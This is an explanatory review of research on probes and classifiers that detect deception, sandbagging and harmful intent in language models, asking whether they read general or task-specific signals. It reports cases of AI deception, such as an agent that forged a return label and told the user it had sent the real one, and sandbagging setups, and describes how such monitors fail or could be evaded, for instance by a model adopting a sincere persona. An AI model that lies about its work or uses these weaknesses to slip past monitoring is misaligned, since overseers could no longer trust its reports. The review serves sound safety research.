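# Are detectors of AI misbehaviour built on domain-general or domain-specific signals?

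## What these detectors are and what a general signal would be

A misbehaviour detector for a language model is a classifier that scores the model's responses, or the requests users send it, for some kind of wrongdoing, such as lying, deceiving, deliberately doing badly on a test, or asking for help with a crime. Some detectors use only text, usually by having a second language model read the transcript. Most of the detectors discussed here use the monitored model's activations, the vectors of numbers its layers compute as it reads or writes each token (a word or part of a word). Activations are appealing because a good lie reads like an honest answer, but the computation that produced it may look different.

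Establishing what such a classifier has learned is harder than establishing whether it works on its own test set. A classifier trained on lies about geography may pick up something that all lies have in common, but it may also pick up something about geography questions or about how the experimenters got the model to lie. The difference matters because safety researchers worry most about capable models deceiving people for their own ends, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that nobody yet has examples of this with trustworthy labels.

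### How a probe works

The standard detector is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations to predict a label such as honest or deceptive. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, follow a typical recipe on Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google. They run a transcript through the model and record the activations at a single layer. They average those vectors over the tokens of the response, leaving out the last five, and rescale each coordinate to zero mean and unit variance. That gives one vector x per response, which a logistic regression turns into a score:

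s = w · x + b

Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the score, is near 1 for deceptive examples and near 0 for honest ones. The weight vector w is the probe's direction, and the score measures how far along that direction a response lies. The probe also needs a threshold, and it flags any response that scores above it.

A cheaper method takes the difference of means. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, averages the activations of 100 harmful prompts (μ₁) and of 100 harmless ones (μ₀), and sets

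w = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

This is the standard linear discriminant if both classes scatter equally in every direction. Real activations scatter much more in some directions than in others. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) estimate that theirs have an effective dimensionality below 100, in a space of 8,192 dimensions. They compared the two methods and a third that corrects for the scatter, and chose logistic regression over averaged tokens. Some probes are not linear. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses a probe with attention over all layers and token positions at once, partly because different forms of deception may lie along many directions.

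### Ranking well and catching little

Researchers mostly report AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random misbehaving example above a random innocent one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than chance, and anything below 0.5 means the detector tends to score innocent examples higher. AUROC is convenient because it needs no threshold, but this also makes it a little misleading, since a monitor in use needs one. When innocent responses vastly outnumber misbehaving ones, even a low false alarm rate overwhelms the people checking the flagged responses. Researchers therefore commonly set the threshold to flag 1% of innocent examples and report the share of misbehaving examples the detector catches.

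Take 1,000 honest responses and 100 deceptive ones. Suppose that 20 of the honest responses are short stories and that the probe, which reacts to invented content, scores all 20 above every deceptive response. The other 980 honest responses score below every deceptive one. Each deceptive response then outranks 980 of the 1,000 honest ones, for an AUROC of 0.98. A 1% false-alarm rate allows ten false alarms, so the threshold has to sit among the stories, with ten above it and ten below. No deceptive response scores that high, and the probe catches nothing. Loosen the rate to 2% and it catches all 100. (The stories are not a fanciful choice: Natarajan and colleagues found that the usual deception probe flags a good deal of innocuous fiction.)

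Real detectors show milder versions of the same thing. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested a probe for false claims by AI agents about what they had done in simulated shopping, email and payment apps. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but with its threshold set for 1% false alarms it caught only 18.9% of the deceptive runs. It caught 56.8% at 2% and all of them at 5%. These figures may overstate its performance, because the false-alarm rate is per turn while the catch rate is per run, and runs averaged 16 turns. Llorente-Saguer reports that a publicly available safety classifier with an AUROC of 0.94 catches 30% of harmful prompts at 1% false alarms.

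The threshold also depends on the innocent examples used to set it. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) reran a well-known deception probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) and found a discrepancy in the code that set its threshold. Correcting it lowered the catch rate at 1% false alarms from at least 96% to 73.2%. A change of domain alone can also make a threshold unreliable. If every score in a new setting rises by the same amount, the AUROC within that setting stays the same, but the old threshold produces many more false alarms.

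### Lying, deception and sandbagging

Cooney and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, count a statement as a lie if it is false and the model believes it to be false, whether or not the model intends to mislead. It is hard to say what a model believes when it will play almost any character, so *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) ties belief to the default assistant. By this definition, a model told to play a flat-earther lies when it denies that the Earth is round, because the same model consistently affirms it when not playing that role.

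Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. They distinguish it from error, hallucination and knowingly false statements that aren't meant to mislead. Lying and deception therefore overlap but are not the same, because an actor can say false lines without deceiving anyone, and someone can deceive without saying anything false by deliberately leaving something out. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) counts both fabrication and deliberate concealment as deception.

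It is hard to verify whether an agent meant to mislead, so Zhang and colleagues label only what its report says or leaves out. Falsification is a claim that the execution record contradicts, concealment leaves out a material fact the agent had already observed, and equivocation hides such a fact behind evasive wording. One of their agents, which had not been asked to lie, failed to forward a shop's return label. It then wrote its own text file under the original filename, emailed that, and told the user it had sent the printable label.

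Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes two ways experimenters have produced it. In one, they instructed the model to answer wrongly whenever the right answer might reveal something dangerous. In the other, they gave the model a goal and told it that scoring above 50% would keep it from deployment. An answer the model knows to be wrong is also a lie under the definition used by Cooney and colleagues. But deliberately poor code contains no assertion, which is one reason to doubt that a lie detector must also detect sandbagging.

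### Where the training examples come from

*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) calls instruction pairs the standard training data for deception probes. An instruction pair contains the same statement twice, once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to deceive. Natarajan and colleagues use a version from earlier work. Its honest system prompt (the standing instruction at the top of a conversation) reads "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and its deceptive one replaces "honest" with "deceptive". The experimenters then feed in a statement, such as one about the size of the blue whale, as though the model had written it. They drop the last five tokens, which cuts the statement off before it becomes true or false.

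Everything that separates the two classes therefore comes from the system prompt. Natarajan and colleagues interpret the probe as detecting an intention to deceive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) says such probes learn whether the instruction was deceptive. No one can tell from the training data alone which interpretation is right, so the wording of the prompt is a confound, meaning that it varies with the label but is not the misbehaviour itself.

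Some detectors are trained on role-play data, in which, as von Klinski and colleagues describe it, a character in a short scenario has a concrete reason to tell the truth or to deceive. Cooney and colleagues let the model answer, ask it "Did you lie?", and train the detector on the model's activations at its yes or no. DolusChat, a large dataset, pairs a truthful and a dishonest response to the same prompt, so a detector can't use the prompt to tell them apart. For testing, Cooney and colleagues wrote 64 system prompts that induce honesty and 64 that induce lying through pressure, role-play or plain instruction. They kept only trivia questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, as evidence that it knows the right answer when it gives a false one.

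It also matters who wrote the text. On-policy text is written by the monitored model itself, unlike the blue-whale sentences. The AgentDecept probe uses the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash while that model processes transcripts that other models produced. Any signal it finds therefore comes from a model reading another model's deception, and may or may not resemble what happens inside the model that is deceiving.

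Detectors of harmful requests usually learn from existing collections of prompts. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, assembled 18 of these collections, containing about 105,000 prompts. Six contain only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so a classifier can label prompts from those eleven correctly just by recognising which collection they came from. Even punctuation can help it do this. Llorente-Saguer noticed that the harmful prompts in one popular collection all end with a full stop, while the harmless instructions in another mostly do not, and stripped the final punctuation from both before training.

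### Harmful intent in the request and in the model

Most detectors of "harmful intent" concern the intent of the person asking. Fomin takes the activations at the last token of the user's message, before the model starts its reply, and Llorente-Saguer also works from the prompt alone. In a prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in an email or web page that the model processes, the intent belongs to the attacker, who is not in the conversation.

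Such a detector will correctly fire when a model recognises a request for a weapon recipe and refuses it, but it will miss a model that quietly sabotages an innocent spreadsheet, because the request contains nothing to find. Llorente-Saguer's results fit this reading. In copies of the models from which other people had removed the refusal mechanism, the AUROC stayed within 0.003 of the original, so the probe evidently tracks what the user asked for and not what the model will do about it. *Telling FIBS* is about detecting sabotage by the model itself, and success at detecting harmful requests is weak evidence about success at that.

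### Existence, use and performance

Arguments about general detectors tend to conflate three claims. The first is that the model has an internal feature whose relation to the misbehaviour is the same in every domain considered. Such a feature is a domain-general signal. The second is that the detector relies on that feature, and not on a domain-specific signal, which predicts misbehaviour in some domains but fails or reverses in others. The third is that the detector transfers well, meaning it performs well in domains it was not trained on.

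A probe can fail to transfer even when a general signal exists and the probe gives it some weight. Suppose activations have two coordinates. The general coordinate is +1 for a lie and −1 for an honest answer in every domain. The local coordinate is +3 for a lie and −3 for an honest answer in domain A, with the signs reversed in domain B. A difference-of-means probe trained in A gets a direction proportional to (1, 3). In B it scores lies at 1 − 9 = −8 and honest answers at −1 + 9 = 8, for an AUROC of zero. Training on equal numbers of examples from both domains would cancel the local coordinate and leave a direction proportional to (1, 0), which separates lies from honest answers in both.

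Ying and colleagues make this point against earlier work that took failed transfer as proof that models have no general representation of truth. They argue that the training may have failed to find one. They add that good transfer does not rule out narrower directions alongside the general one.

A general signal may not exist. Smith and colleagues compare this possibility to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks (moving one piece to unmask an attack by another). An opponent can easily see the pattern, but the program may find each move by searching through possible continuations, with no internal "discovered attack" feature. They think this exact mechanism is unlikely in language models, but by default they expect simple, reflex-like deception to use different mechanisms in different cases. Even without a shared cause, a detector could work by picking up a common side effect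 of deception. Interrogators, for example, rely on stress, which often accompanies lying in people but is not part of what lying is.

The direction a probe finds depends on how the probe is built as well as on the model. Llorente-Saguer extracted activations from the same layer in two ways, taking either the maximum over the prompt's tokens or the value at the final token, and got harm directions about 73° apart. Each direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts well when applied to the other's activations. This result does not support the assumption that a model has a single harm direction or a single deception direction.

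### What counts as a domain

Each of these claims depends on how the experimenter chooses to divide the examples into domains. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) had a small model lie about 12 facts in each of three subjects: country capitals, science (such as chemical symbols) and history. A probe trained on any one subject perfectly separated lies from honest answers in the other two. But every lie came from the same prompt, which invites the model to play a fiction game, and every honest answer came from a short direct question. A probe that had learned only to spot the game would have scored just as well. The experiment therefore shows perfect transfer if each subject counts as a domain, but it doesn't test transfer between prompt templates, because all the lies share one. Nyoma also notes this limitation, and proposes a stricter test that trains the probe on the fiction game and tests it on lies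 the model tells to win at bluffing.

Other studies draw the line elsewhere, and each choice leaves something constant that a detector could lean on.

| What separates the domains | Study | Domains | What they may still share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the lie | Nyoma | Geography, science, history | One prompt template |
| Kind of truth | Ying and colleagues | Definitional, empirical, logical, fictional, ethical | Short claims written for the model |
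| Source of the prompts | Fomin | 18 datasets | Styles of attack that recur across datasets |
| Type of deception | Natarajan and colleagues | 16, among them bluff, white lie and forgery | An explicit instruction to deceive |
| Origin of the lying | Cooney and colleagues | Prompted lies, lies instilled by training | Beliefs that researchers could check |

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) divides deception both by whether anyone told the model to deceive and by whether the model fabricates or omits information. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) treats whole datasets as domains, training on role-play and testing on sandbagging and on a simulated trader who hides insider dealing from the boss. Those datasets differ in subject, format and kind of misbehaviour. Success across them would therefore be much stronger evidence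 of a general signal than Nyoma's, but a failure would not show which difference caused it.

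## The case that detectors read a signal shared across tasks

The argument for a shared signal starts with what a model needs in order to lie. A model can give a wrong answer by mistake without representing the right one, but a false answer is a lie only if the model believes otherwise. To lie well, the model must also keep track of the fact that it is lying, or its next statement may reveal the truth. Its activations should therefore encode both what is true and the fact that its response departs from it. Neither has much to do with the subject of the lie. If the model encodes them the same way whether it is lying about a planet or a share trade, a probe could learn that encoding from simple statements that are easy to label and still work in complicated settings where nobody has labels.

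Smith and colleagues accept the first step, that deception requires the ability to know what is false. They also allow that detectors trained on simple deception may carry over to more complex deception. They cite steering vectors as a precedent. These are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, and they can work reasonably well even when derived from a single pair of prompts. Smith and colleagues are less sure that simple lies depend on knowing what is false. A model fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice may do so by reflex, as an opossum plays dead, without using any knowledge of the truth. The argument is therefore strongest for calculated deception, but it is hard to show that any existing training example is of that kind.

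It is also not obvious why a model trained to predict text would represent truth. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer one possible explanation in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. They trained a tiny one-layer network on data in which true statements tend to appear next to other true statements, and false ones next to false ones, so recognising that the text so far is false helps to predict what comes next. The network memorised individual facts within a few steps. It took much longer to begin separating true from false linearly, which then lowered its prediction error. A feature that arises this way would track how reliable a text is whatever its subject, as the shared-signal view requires. However, the toy setup includes only true and false text, not a speaker who lies.

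### One truth direction, then two

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a general truth feature in Meta's LLaMA-2 models. They wrote simple sentences from templates, saying which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means or which of two numbers is larger, and recorded the models' activations at the full stop. In the two larger models, of 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on number comparisons classified the sentences about Spanish words as true or false with over 95% accuracy. Transfer was worse in the 7-billion-parameter model, so they think a general notion of truth emerges as models get larger.

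True sentences are often also the more probable ones, so they checked whether the probes had merely learned probability. They trained other probes on non-factual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. Those did worse than chance on some datasets, especially where true sentences tend to be improbable. (After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model's top guess among countries is France.)

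They also tested whether the model uses the directions, by adding each one to the activations of a false sentence and measuring how far the model's verdict, TRUE or FALSE, moved towards the verdict it gives true sentences. A score of 0 means no movement and 1 means the verdict moved all the way. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a difference-of-means direction from sentences about cities and their negations scored 0.85. The logistic-regression direction from the same data scored only 0.33, although the two classify about equally well. Good classification is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found a direction the model uses.

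All of this evidence concerns whether sentences are true. Marks and Tegmark leave deception out, and because their sentences are uncontroversial, they cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed". They also report a failure at one layer of the 13-billion-parameter model, where true and false sentences about cities separated along one direction and their negations separated along another, roughly perpendicular to it. They suggest that a second feature interferes, such as how closely two words are associated. For example, the associated words "Beijing" and "China" appear together in a true affirmative sentence and in a false negated one.

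In 2024 Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, made this into a two-part account. Let t be +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. Apart from a constant, the truth-related part of the activation is then

a = t·g + t·p·q

where g is a general truth direction and q is one whose sign depends on the negation. Affirmative sentences separate along g + q and negated ones along g − q. Suppose g and q are perpendicular. A probe that learned g + q from affirmative sentences gives a true negated sentence a score of |g|² − |q|², which is zero if the two have equal length and has the wrong sign if q is longer. With equal lengths, g + q and g − q are also perpendicular, as in the failure Marks and Tegmark saw. Training on equal numbers of both kinds cancels q and leaves g.

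Bürger and colleagues found this structure in LLaMA and Gemma models and built a classifier that learns g from short labelled sentences. They tested it on scenarios in which LLaMA3-8B-Instruct writes the lie itself after some preliminary context. An online summary of *Truth is Universal* reports 95% accuracy for the classifier on these scenarios and 79% for logistic regression, but the conference abstract reports 82% for the classifier. Either result was early evidence that a detector trained on simple sentences can pick up something more like real lying. A reader of the summary asked whether g might be a blend of narrower features that would stop occurring together in, say, French text, and the reply acknowledged that the experiments could not rule this out.

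Later tests soon showed limits. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, turned the same sentences into conversations with an assistant. Probes transferred well to short conversations that ended on the lie, but very poorly to longer ones where small talk followed the lie. The classifier from Bürger and colleagues also transferred poorly to the longer conversations. Performance improved a great deal when every conversation ended with a fixed request to consider whether it contained lies, and a request to count letters also helped, though less. This looks more like a failure to find the signal at the final token, where the probe takes its activations, than proof that the signal is missing.

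Other failures are harder to explain that way. Ying and colleagues found that truth probes score close to chance on sycophantic lies, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user. von Klinski and colleagues, who include Bürger, tested eight published probes on models playing characters with false beliefs. Many failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers were given under the same character prompt. Many probes' scores also strongly tracked whether the response followed instructions or how likely its wording was.

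### From half-finished facts to insider trading

The best-known evidence that detectors trained on simple examples can pick up deception itself comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). The paper used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, and tried two training sets, one of instruction pairs and one of responses to simple role-play scenarios.

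Bajwa and Poesio (2026) rebuilt the instruction-pair probe in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. They give "The planet Pluto was reclassified as" as an example of its half-finished statements. The original probe is a logistic regression at layer 22 of 80 that scores every token of the response and averages the scores.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested their probes on much richer material. In the role-play test, each question to a character gets one honest and one deceptive answer. In the insider-trading test, the model acts as a trading bot that receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades anyway, its manager asks whether it had inside information, giving it an opportunity to lie. A third test covered sandbagging.

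AUROCs for distinguishing deceptive from honest responses ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. Bajwa and Poesio report an AUROC of 0.964 for the logistic-regression probe on role-play. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat, the probe detected 95–99% of deceptive responses, but this share fell sharply when Cooney and colleagues corrected the threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call such probes promising for future monitoring but "insufficient as a robust defence against deception".

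A half-finished sentence about Pluto and a trader's report to a manager differ in subject, length and format, and in whether the model wrote the text. If the instruction-pair probe had learned only about facts or short sentences, it should have failed to transfer from one to the other. The probe therefore detects some signal that the two tasks share, but whether that signal is deception is still an open question.

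The catch rate is weaker evidence than the AUROC because its innocent examples are chats unrelated to deception. A probe that fired whenever deception came up as a topic, even in an honest answer, would also have a high catch rate. *The Geometry of Lies* cites these probes as a case where training picked up on deception-related scenarios. The AUROC is harder to explain this way because it compares the deceptive responses with honest ones.

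Chughtai, a co-author of the original work, later joined Smith and Nanda in raising a deeper problem. The trading bot is named Alpha and has an elaborate persona, so the model may take the scenario as an instruction to play a deceitful character, in which case it isn't deceiving anyone. They illustrate this with a similar benchmark called MASK. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was cast as a secret service agent who had to hide a security breach from the President, it added stage directions about the agent's posture and adrenaline to its reply. One of the two training sets for the Llama probe tells the model to be deceptive, and the other consists entirely of role-play. A signal for playing a deceptive part would be shared across all of this material and could produce the same AUROCs, but it might not be present in a model that deceives people for its own ends.

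The rebuild by Bajwa and Poesio makes the transfer look more dependent on format. They trained probes on 306 facts using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model, and the probes scored at or near the ceiling on held-out facts. They then tested the probes on two new sets. In AI Liar, the honest and deceptive versions of each of 27 scenarios have the same answer and differ only in the system prompt, as in training. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.992. In the role-play set, the prompt stays the same and the answer changes, and the best probe had an AUROC of 0.706.

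Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the larger model's score of 0.964 on role-play is an effect of scale, which would fit the results from Marks and Tegmark. They may be right, but they also cite earlier work on probes for high-stakes conversations, in which going from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised the AUROC only from 0.887 to 0.916. If scale explains the deception gap, its effect is much larger for deception than for high-stakes conversations, and comparing one small model with one large one can't show whether scale is the cause.

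### Personas as the shared signal

Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, propose that the shared signal might be the persona a model adopts. A language model learns from text by many kinds of author, and on this account it infers what kind of character is speaking and continues in that character. Deception about a merger and deception about a medical record would then both come from the model adopting a deceptive persona, so a probe should target that persona rather than the particular lie.

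Their construction uses no labelled lies. They had Llama 3.2-3B play eight deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor, a gatekeeper and a cover-up operator, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and an archivist. Each role came in two versions and answered the same ten questions, for example whether to mention serious risks left out of a favourable summary. They averaged the layer-14 activations over the tokens of each answer, and then over the answers, to get one vector v for each role. After subtracting the average of all the roles, they computed

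d = mean of v over deceptive roles − mean of v over honest roles

The first principal component of the role vectors, the direction along which they vary most, was enough alone to cleanly separate the deceptive roles from the honest ones. The model's default assistant persona was close to the honest group.

Mahadik and Skapars tested two ways to score a response on ten datasets. The first uses the response's projection onto d or onto the first component as its score. The second projects each response onto the first three components and trains a logistic regression on those three numbers instead of the thousands of raw activations. Five of the datasets contain deception, including role-play, instructed lies and a game of persuasion, and the other five contain sycophancy. For sycophancy, they built a second set of roles that contrasts characters such as a flatterer and a yes-man with characters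 such as a skeptic and a blunt adviser.

The simple projections transferred usefully to the unseen datasets. The trained probes also improved on most pairs of different training and test datasets, with the largest gains where the ordinary probe had done worst. Performance fell on some pairs that were already strong and on some tests that used the same dataset as training. This is roughly what one would expect if the projection discards features specific to a dataset, since those features help a probe on that dataset but hurt it on others.

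But the gain may not come from the personas, because a probe with three inputs has much less room to overfit than one with thousands. Mahadik and Skapars therefore ran two controls, projecting the activations onto random subspaces or onto principal components of the dataset. They conclude that persona vectors give probes a useful bias towards features that transfer. The random control is easier to beat, because a random direction in a large space usually retains little of any particular signal. Beating it would show that persona vectors capture relevant information, but not that they are the best directions to project onto.

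*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, which Skapars co-wrote, shows that probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct can nearly match probes trained directly on the test data if they use a small, well-chosen subset of the training data's components. Another language model could find some of these components by reading the examples that scored highest and lowest on each and judging whether they suggested a kind of deception that would transfer. On the insider-trading reports, probes using the components it chose closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and one trained on those reports. This supports the idea that tasks share a signal that ordinary probes underuse. It gives less support to the persona explanation, because the components came from ordinary training data.

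Sycophancy was less unified than deception. The five sycophancy datasets fell into two clusters, and probes transferred very well within each cluster but poorly between them. Mahadik and Skapars leave open whether the clusters are distinct persona states or result from how they built the persona axis. The axis seems unlikely to fully explain the split, since probes on raw activations already showed it, but differences between the datasets could also have caused it. Projecting onto the persona components improved transfer between the clusters. An axis built from the deceptive and sycophantic roles together also helped many probes transfer from one behaviour to the other, and the gains were again largest where raw probes did badly.

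The combined axis suggests a signal even broader than deception, perhaps something like "not being a straightforward assistant". Such a signal would be useful for monitoring, but it could also flag harmless characters. Roles differ in style as well as honesty, and all eight deceptive roles work by controlling what they disclose. *The Geometry of Lies* also mentions that a deceptive model could escape a persona detector altogether by adopting the persona of someone who doesn't know the answer, because that persona would be sincere. *The Geometry of Lies* reports that the original direction, when rebuilt in a 70-billion-parameter model, ranked honest answers above lies about what the model knew.

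### Perfect transfer with one template

Nyoma found perfect transfer in all six pairings of geography, science and history, which is on paper the most impressive transfer result. The result also held across layers, with the AUROC from geography to science never falling below 0.965. But every lie came from the same fiction-game template, so the result doesn't show whether the detectors responded to deception or to the template. Changing the subject is also a mild test, because Natarajan and colleagues found that the system prompt mattered much more than the training data.

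Nyoma also varied the template, using a bluffing game in which the model had to make the user believe something false. This experiment covered three small models from different families. Their activations are not directly comparable, so Nyoma described each response by how similar its activations were to those from 48 neutral prompts given to every model. A probe trained on one game and tested on the other had a mean AUROC of 0.873 within a family and 0.821 across families.

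These lower figures are better evidence than the perfect ones, because a probe can't achieve them just by recognising the fiction game. Still, both games ask the model to put forward something false, so a probe could succeed by detecting that request. It could also be detecting prompt length, since the lie prompts were longer. To test this, Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler to match and repeated the transfer between model families within the fiction game. Transfer between two of the families held up, at 0.87 to 0.90, but the pairings with the third, Phi-3, collapsed or reversed, with one falling from 0.96 to nearly zero. The padding affected Phi-3's activations unusually strongly, so Nyoma treats the Phi-3 result as unresolved.

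Another of Nyoma's experiments goes more directly at the premise that a liar must hold on to the truth. One copy of GPT-2, a small early language model, learned to answer correctly unless a trigger word appeared, and then to give a wrong answer. A second copy learned only the wrong answers. When both give the same wrong answer, only the first should have a conflicting truth in memory. Nyoma compared them with a measure called residual rank,

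R = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

where the σ are the singular values, from largest to smallest, of a layer's activations arranged with one row per token. R is high when eight directions are not enough to summarise the activations. It averaged 0.165 for the copy that knew the truth and 0.077 for the one that didn't, almost the same as for honest answers.

The prompts don't match, because only the first copy's lies come with the trigger word. This weakens what would otherwise be a striking confirmation. A matrix has no more non-zero singular values than it has rows, so on short prompts a few extra tokens can raise R by themselves. Nyoma controlled for length in a later experiment with a Qwen model, and all 20 lies still scored above their honest counterparts. However, the padding repeated a single word, which probably adds less variety than a real instruction of the same length.

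Adding or subtracting the deception direction also failed to control whether models lied. Nyoma added it to a Qwen model's activations during honest answers. In eight attempts, the model produced incoherent text or expressed uncertainty, but never told a plausible lie. Subtracting the direction while the model was lying never made it tell the truth. When Bajwa and Poesio added the difference-of-means direction, the model became much more likely to judge an honest transcript deceptive on their training format, but its own answers on AI Liar and role-play became hardly more deceptive. The interventions that worked for Marks and Tegmark also changed the model's judgements of text rather than its behaviour. A detector can work even if its direction doesn't cause deception, provided that deception reliably leaves the same trace. But these experiments do not show that the trace is the knowledge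 a model needs in order to lie.

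## The case that detectors read features of their training tasks

Training a probe means finding weights that predict labels from vectors, so the probe can use any difference between the two classes, whether or not it relates to lying or harm. In most training sets, the classes differ in wording, format or system prompt as well as in the misbehaviour. On this view, such differences are easier to detect than a model's intent, so a probe relies mostly on them and fails when they change.

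A small calculation shows how a linear probe can come to rely mostly on the wording of prompts. Training usually penalises the sum of the probe's squared weights, to discourage extreme values. Suppose that one coordinate of the activations tracks intent, and is +1 for lies and −1 for honest answers. Suppose also that nine others track the prompt's wording and take the same values in the training data, since a model must keep track of wording to predict the next word. Each of the ten coordinates then predicts the training labels perfectly. To score lies at 1 and honest answers at −1 from the intent coordinate alone, the probe needs a weight of 1, for a penalty of 1. The nine wording coordinates can produce the same scores with weights of 1/9, for a penalty of 9 × (1/9)² = 1/9. The penalty is smallest when all ten coordinates have a weight of 1/10, so intent supplies only a tenth of the score.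 In a new domain where the same wording goes with honesty, lies score (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8 and honest answers score 0.8, so the probe ranks them the wrong way round even though it still uses the intent feature.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

The best-known early evidence comes from *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023), which rebuilt a method from Azaria and Mitchell. In this method, a small neural network called a probe reads a model's activations near the end of a sentence and predicts whether the sentence is true. The sentences covered subjects such as animals, cities, companies and chemical elements. To check for a general representation of truth, Azaria and Mitchell had designed a test on subjects left out of training. The rebuilt probes did fairly well on it, correctly classifying 81–83% of scientific facts and 72–77% of statements about companies.

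Levinstein and Herrmann then negated the test sentences, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated sentences were true, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Probes from three layers scored 37–41% on negated facts and 43–56% on negated statements about companies, and five of the six scores were below chance.

Levinstein and Herrmann suggest, as one possibility, that the probes had learned the feature "true and contains no negation", but a probe using that feature would reject every negated sentence and score about 50%. A probe that scores 37% must accept false negated sentences more often than true ones. This fits the word-association feature that Marks and Tegmark proposed, and the direction in *Truth is Universal* whose sign depends on negation. Adding 550 negated sentences about the other subject to the training data raised accuracy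 only to 53–63%. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the original probes had probably not found a representation of truth. Adding so few negated sentences is a weak test of whether better data would help, though, because the training data contained more than 16,000 affirmative ones, and the sign-changing direction cancels only when the two kinds are balanced.

Their conceptual argument is harder to answer. Supervised training needs sentences that people can label true or false, and for those sentences "true" nearly coincides with "commonly believed", "easily verified online" and "acceptable to say". Researchers can choose data that rules out some of these alternatives, but not all of them, because nobody can confidently label many of the sentences that would separate truth from common belief. A detector would be most useful for those hard-to-label sentences.

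Training without labels does not avoid the problem. Contrast-consistent search, a method from Burns and colleagues, gives a probe pairs consisting of a sentence and its negation. If p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of truth that the probe assigns to the two, training minimises

(1 − p₊ − p₋)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term of the loss makes the probabilities for a sentence and its negation add up to 1, and the second makes the probe confident. A probe that assigns 1 to every affirmative sentence and 0 to every negated one gets a loss of zero without any information about truth. Burns and colleagues rescale the activations to prevent this, but when Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method, the last-layer probe still gave affirmative sentences an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, and its accuracy was 55%.

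### A different direction for each task

If a general truth signal dominated what probes learn, probes trained on different tasks should end up with similar directions. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, had three models answer questions from seven datasets, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic, and trained a probe on each dataset to predict whether the model's answer was right. They compared the directions by cosine similarity,

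cos θ = (w₁ · w₂) / (‖w₁‖ ‖w₂‖)

which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the model they report in most detail, Qwen 2.5 7B, most pairs were below 0.5. Two general-knowledge datasets exceeded 0.7, and probes transferred well between them, but the biology and arithmetic probes were largely isolated. When Azizian and colleagues forced the probes to use few coordinates, most pairs of probes had less than 15% of those coordinates in common.

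Training on more varied data didn't solve the problem. Probes trained on six of the datasets did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on it. The best weighted sum of the six separate directions also did much worse. A more elaborate detector, which sends each input to some of 16 small networks, did no better than a linear probe.

Yet one linear probe trained on all seven datasets performed almost as well as the seven specialised probes, and so did a probe made by adding the specialised probes' weights together. Nearly perpendicular directions would explain this, because each one then barely interferes with the others. A single detector can therefore cover every task in its training set without using any signal the tasks share, so good results on a broad benchmark are weak evidence of a general signal if the training data covered the same tasks.

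*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) found a similar pattern in five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. It compared directions for correct answers to school science questions, biology questions and questions that invite common misconceptions. No pair had a cosine similarity above 0.31, and most similarities were within 0.17 of zero. The directions were most separate in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one of the largest tested. This is some evidence against the idea that truth representations merge as models grow, although the range of sizes is narrow.

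Low similarity is not enough to show that two probes use different signals. Llorente-Saguer's two harm directions were 73° apart (a cosine of 0.29), and each still worked on the other's activations. The evidence for different signals is therefore mostly the failed transfer. Azizian and colleagues' labels also record whether an answer was correct, not whether the model lied. A model may get a trivia question wrong because it never learned the fact and an arithmetic problem wrong because it slipped, and there is little reason to expect those errors to produce the same signal. When a model lies, it has the right answer and gives another. The results are good evidence against a universal detector of wrong answers, but weaker evidence about deception.

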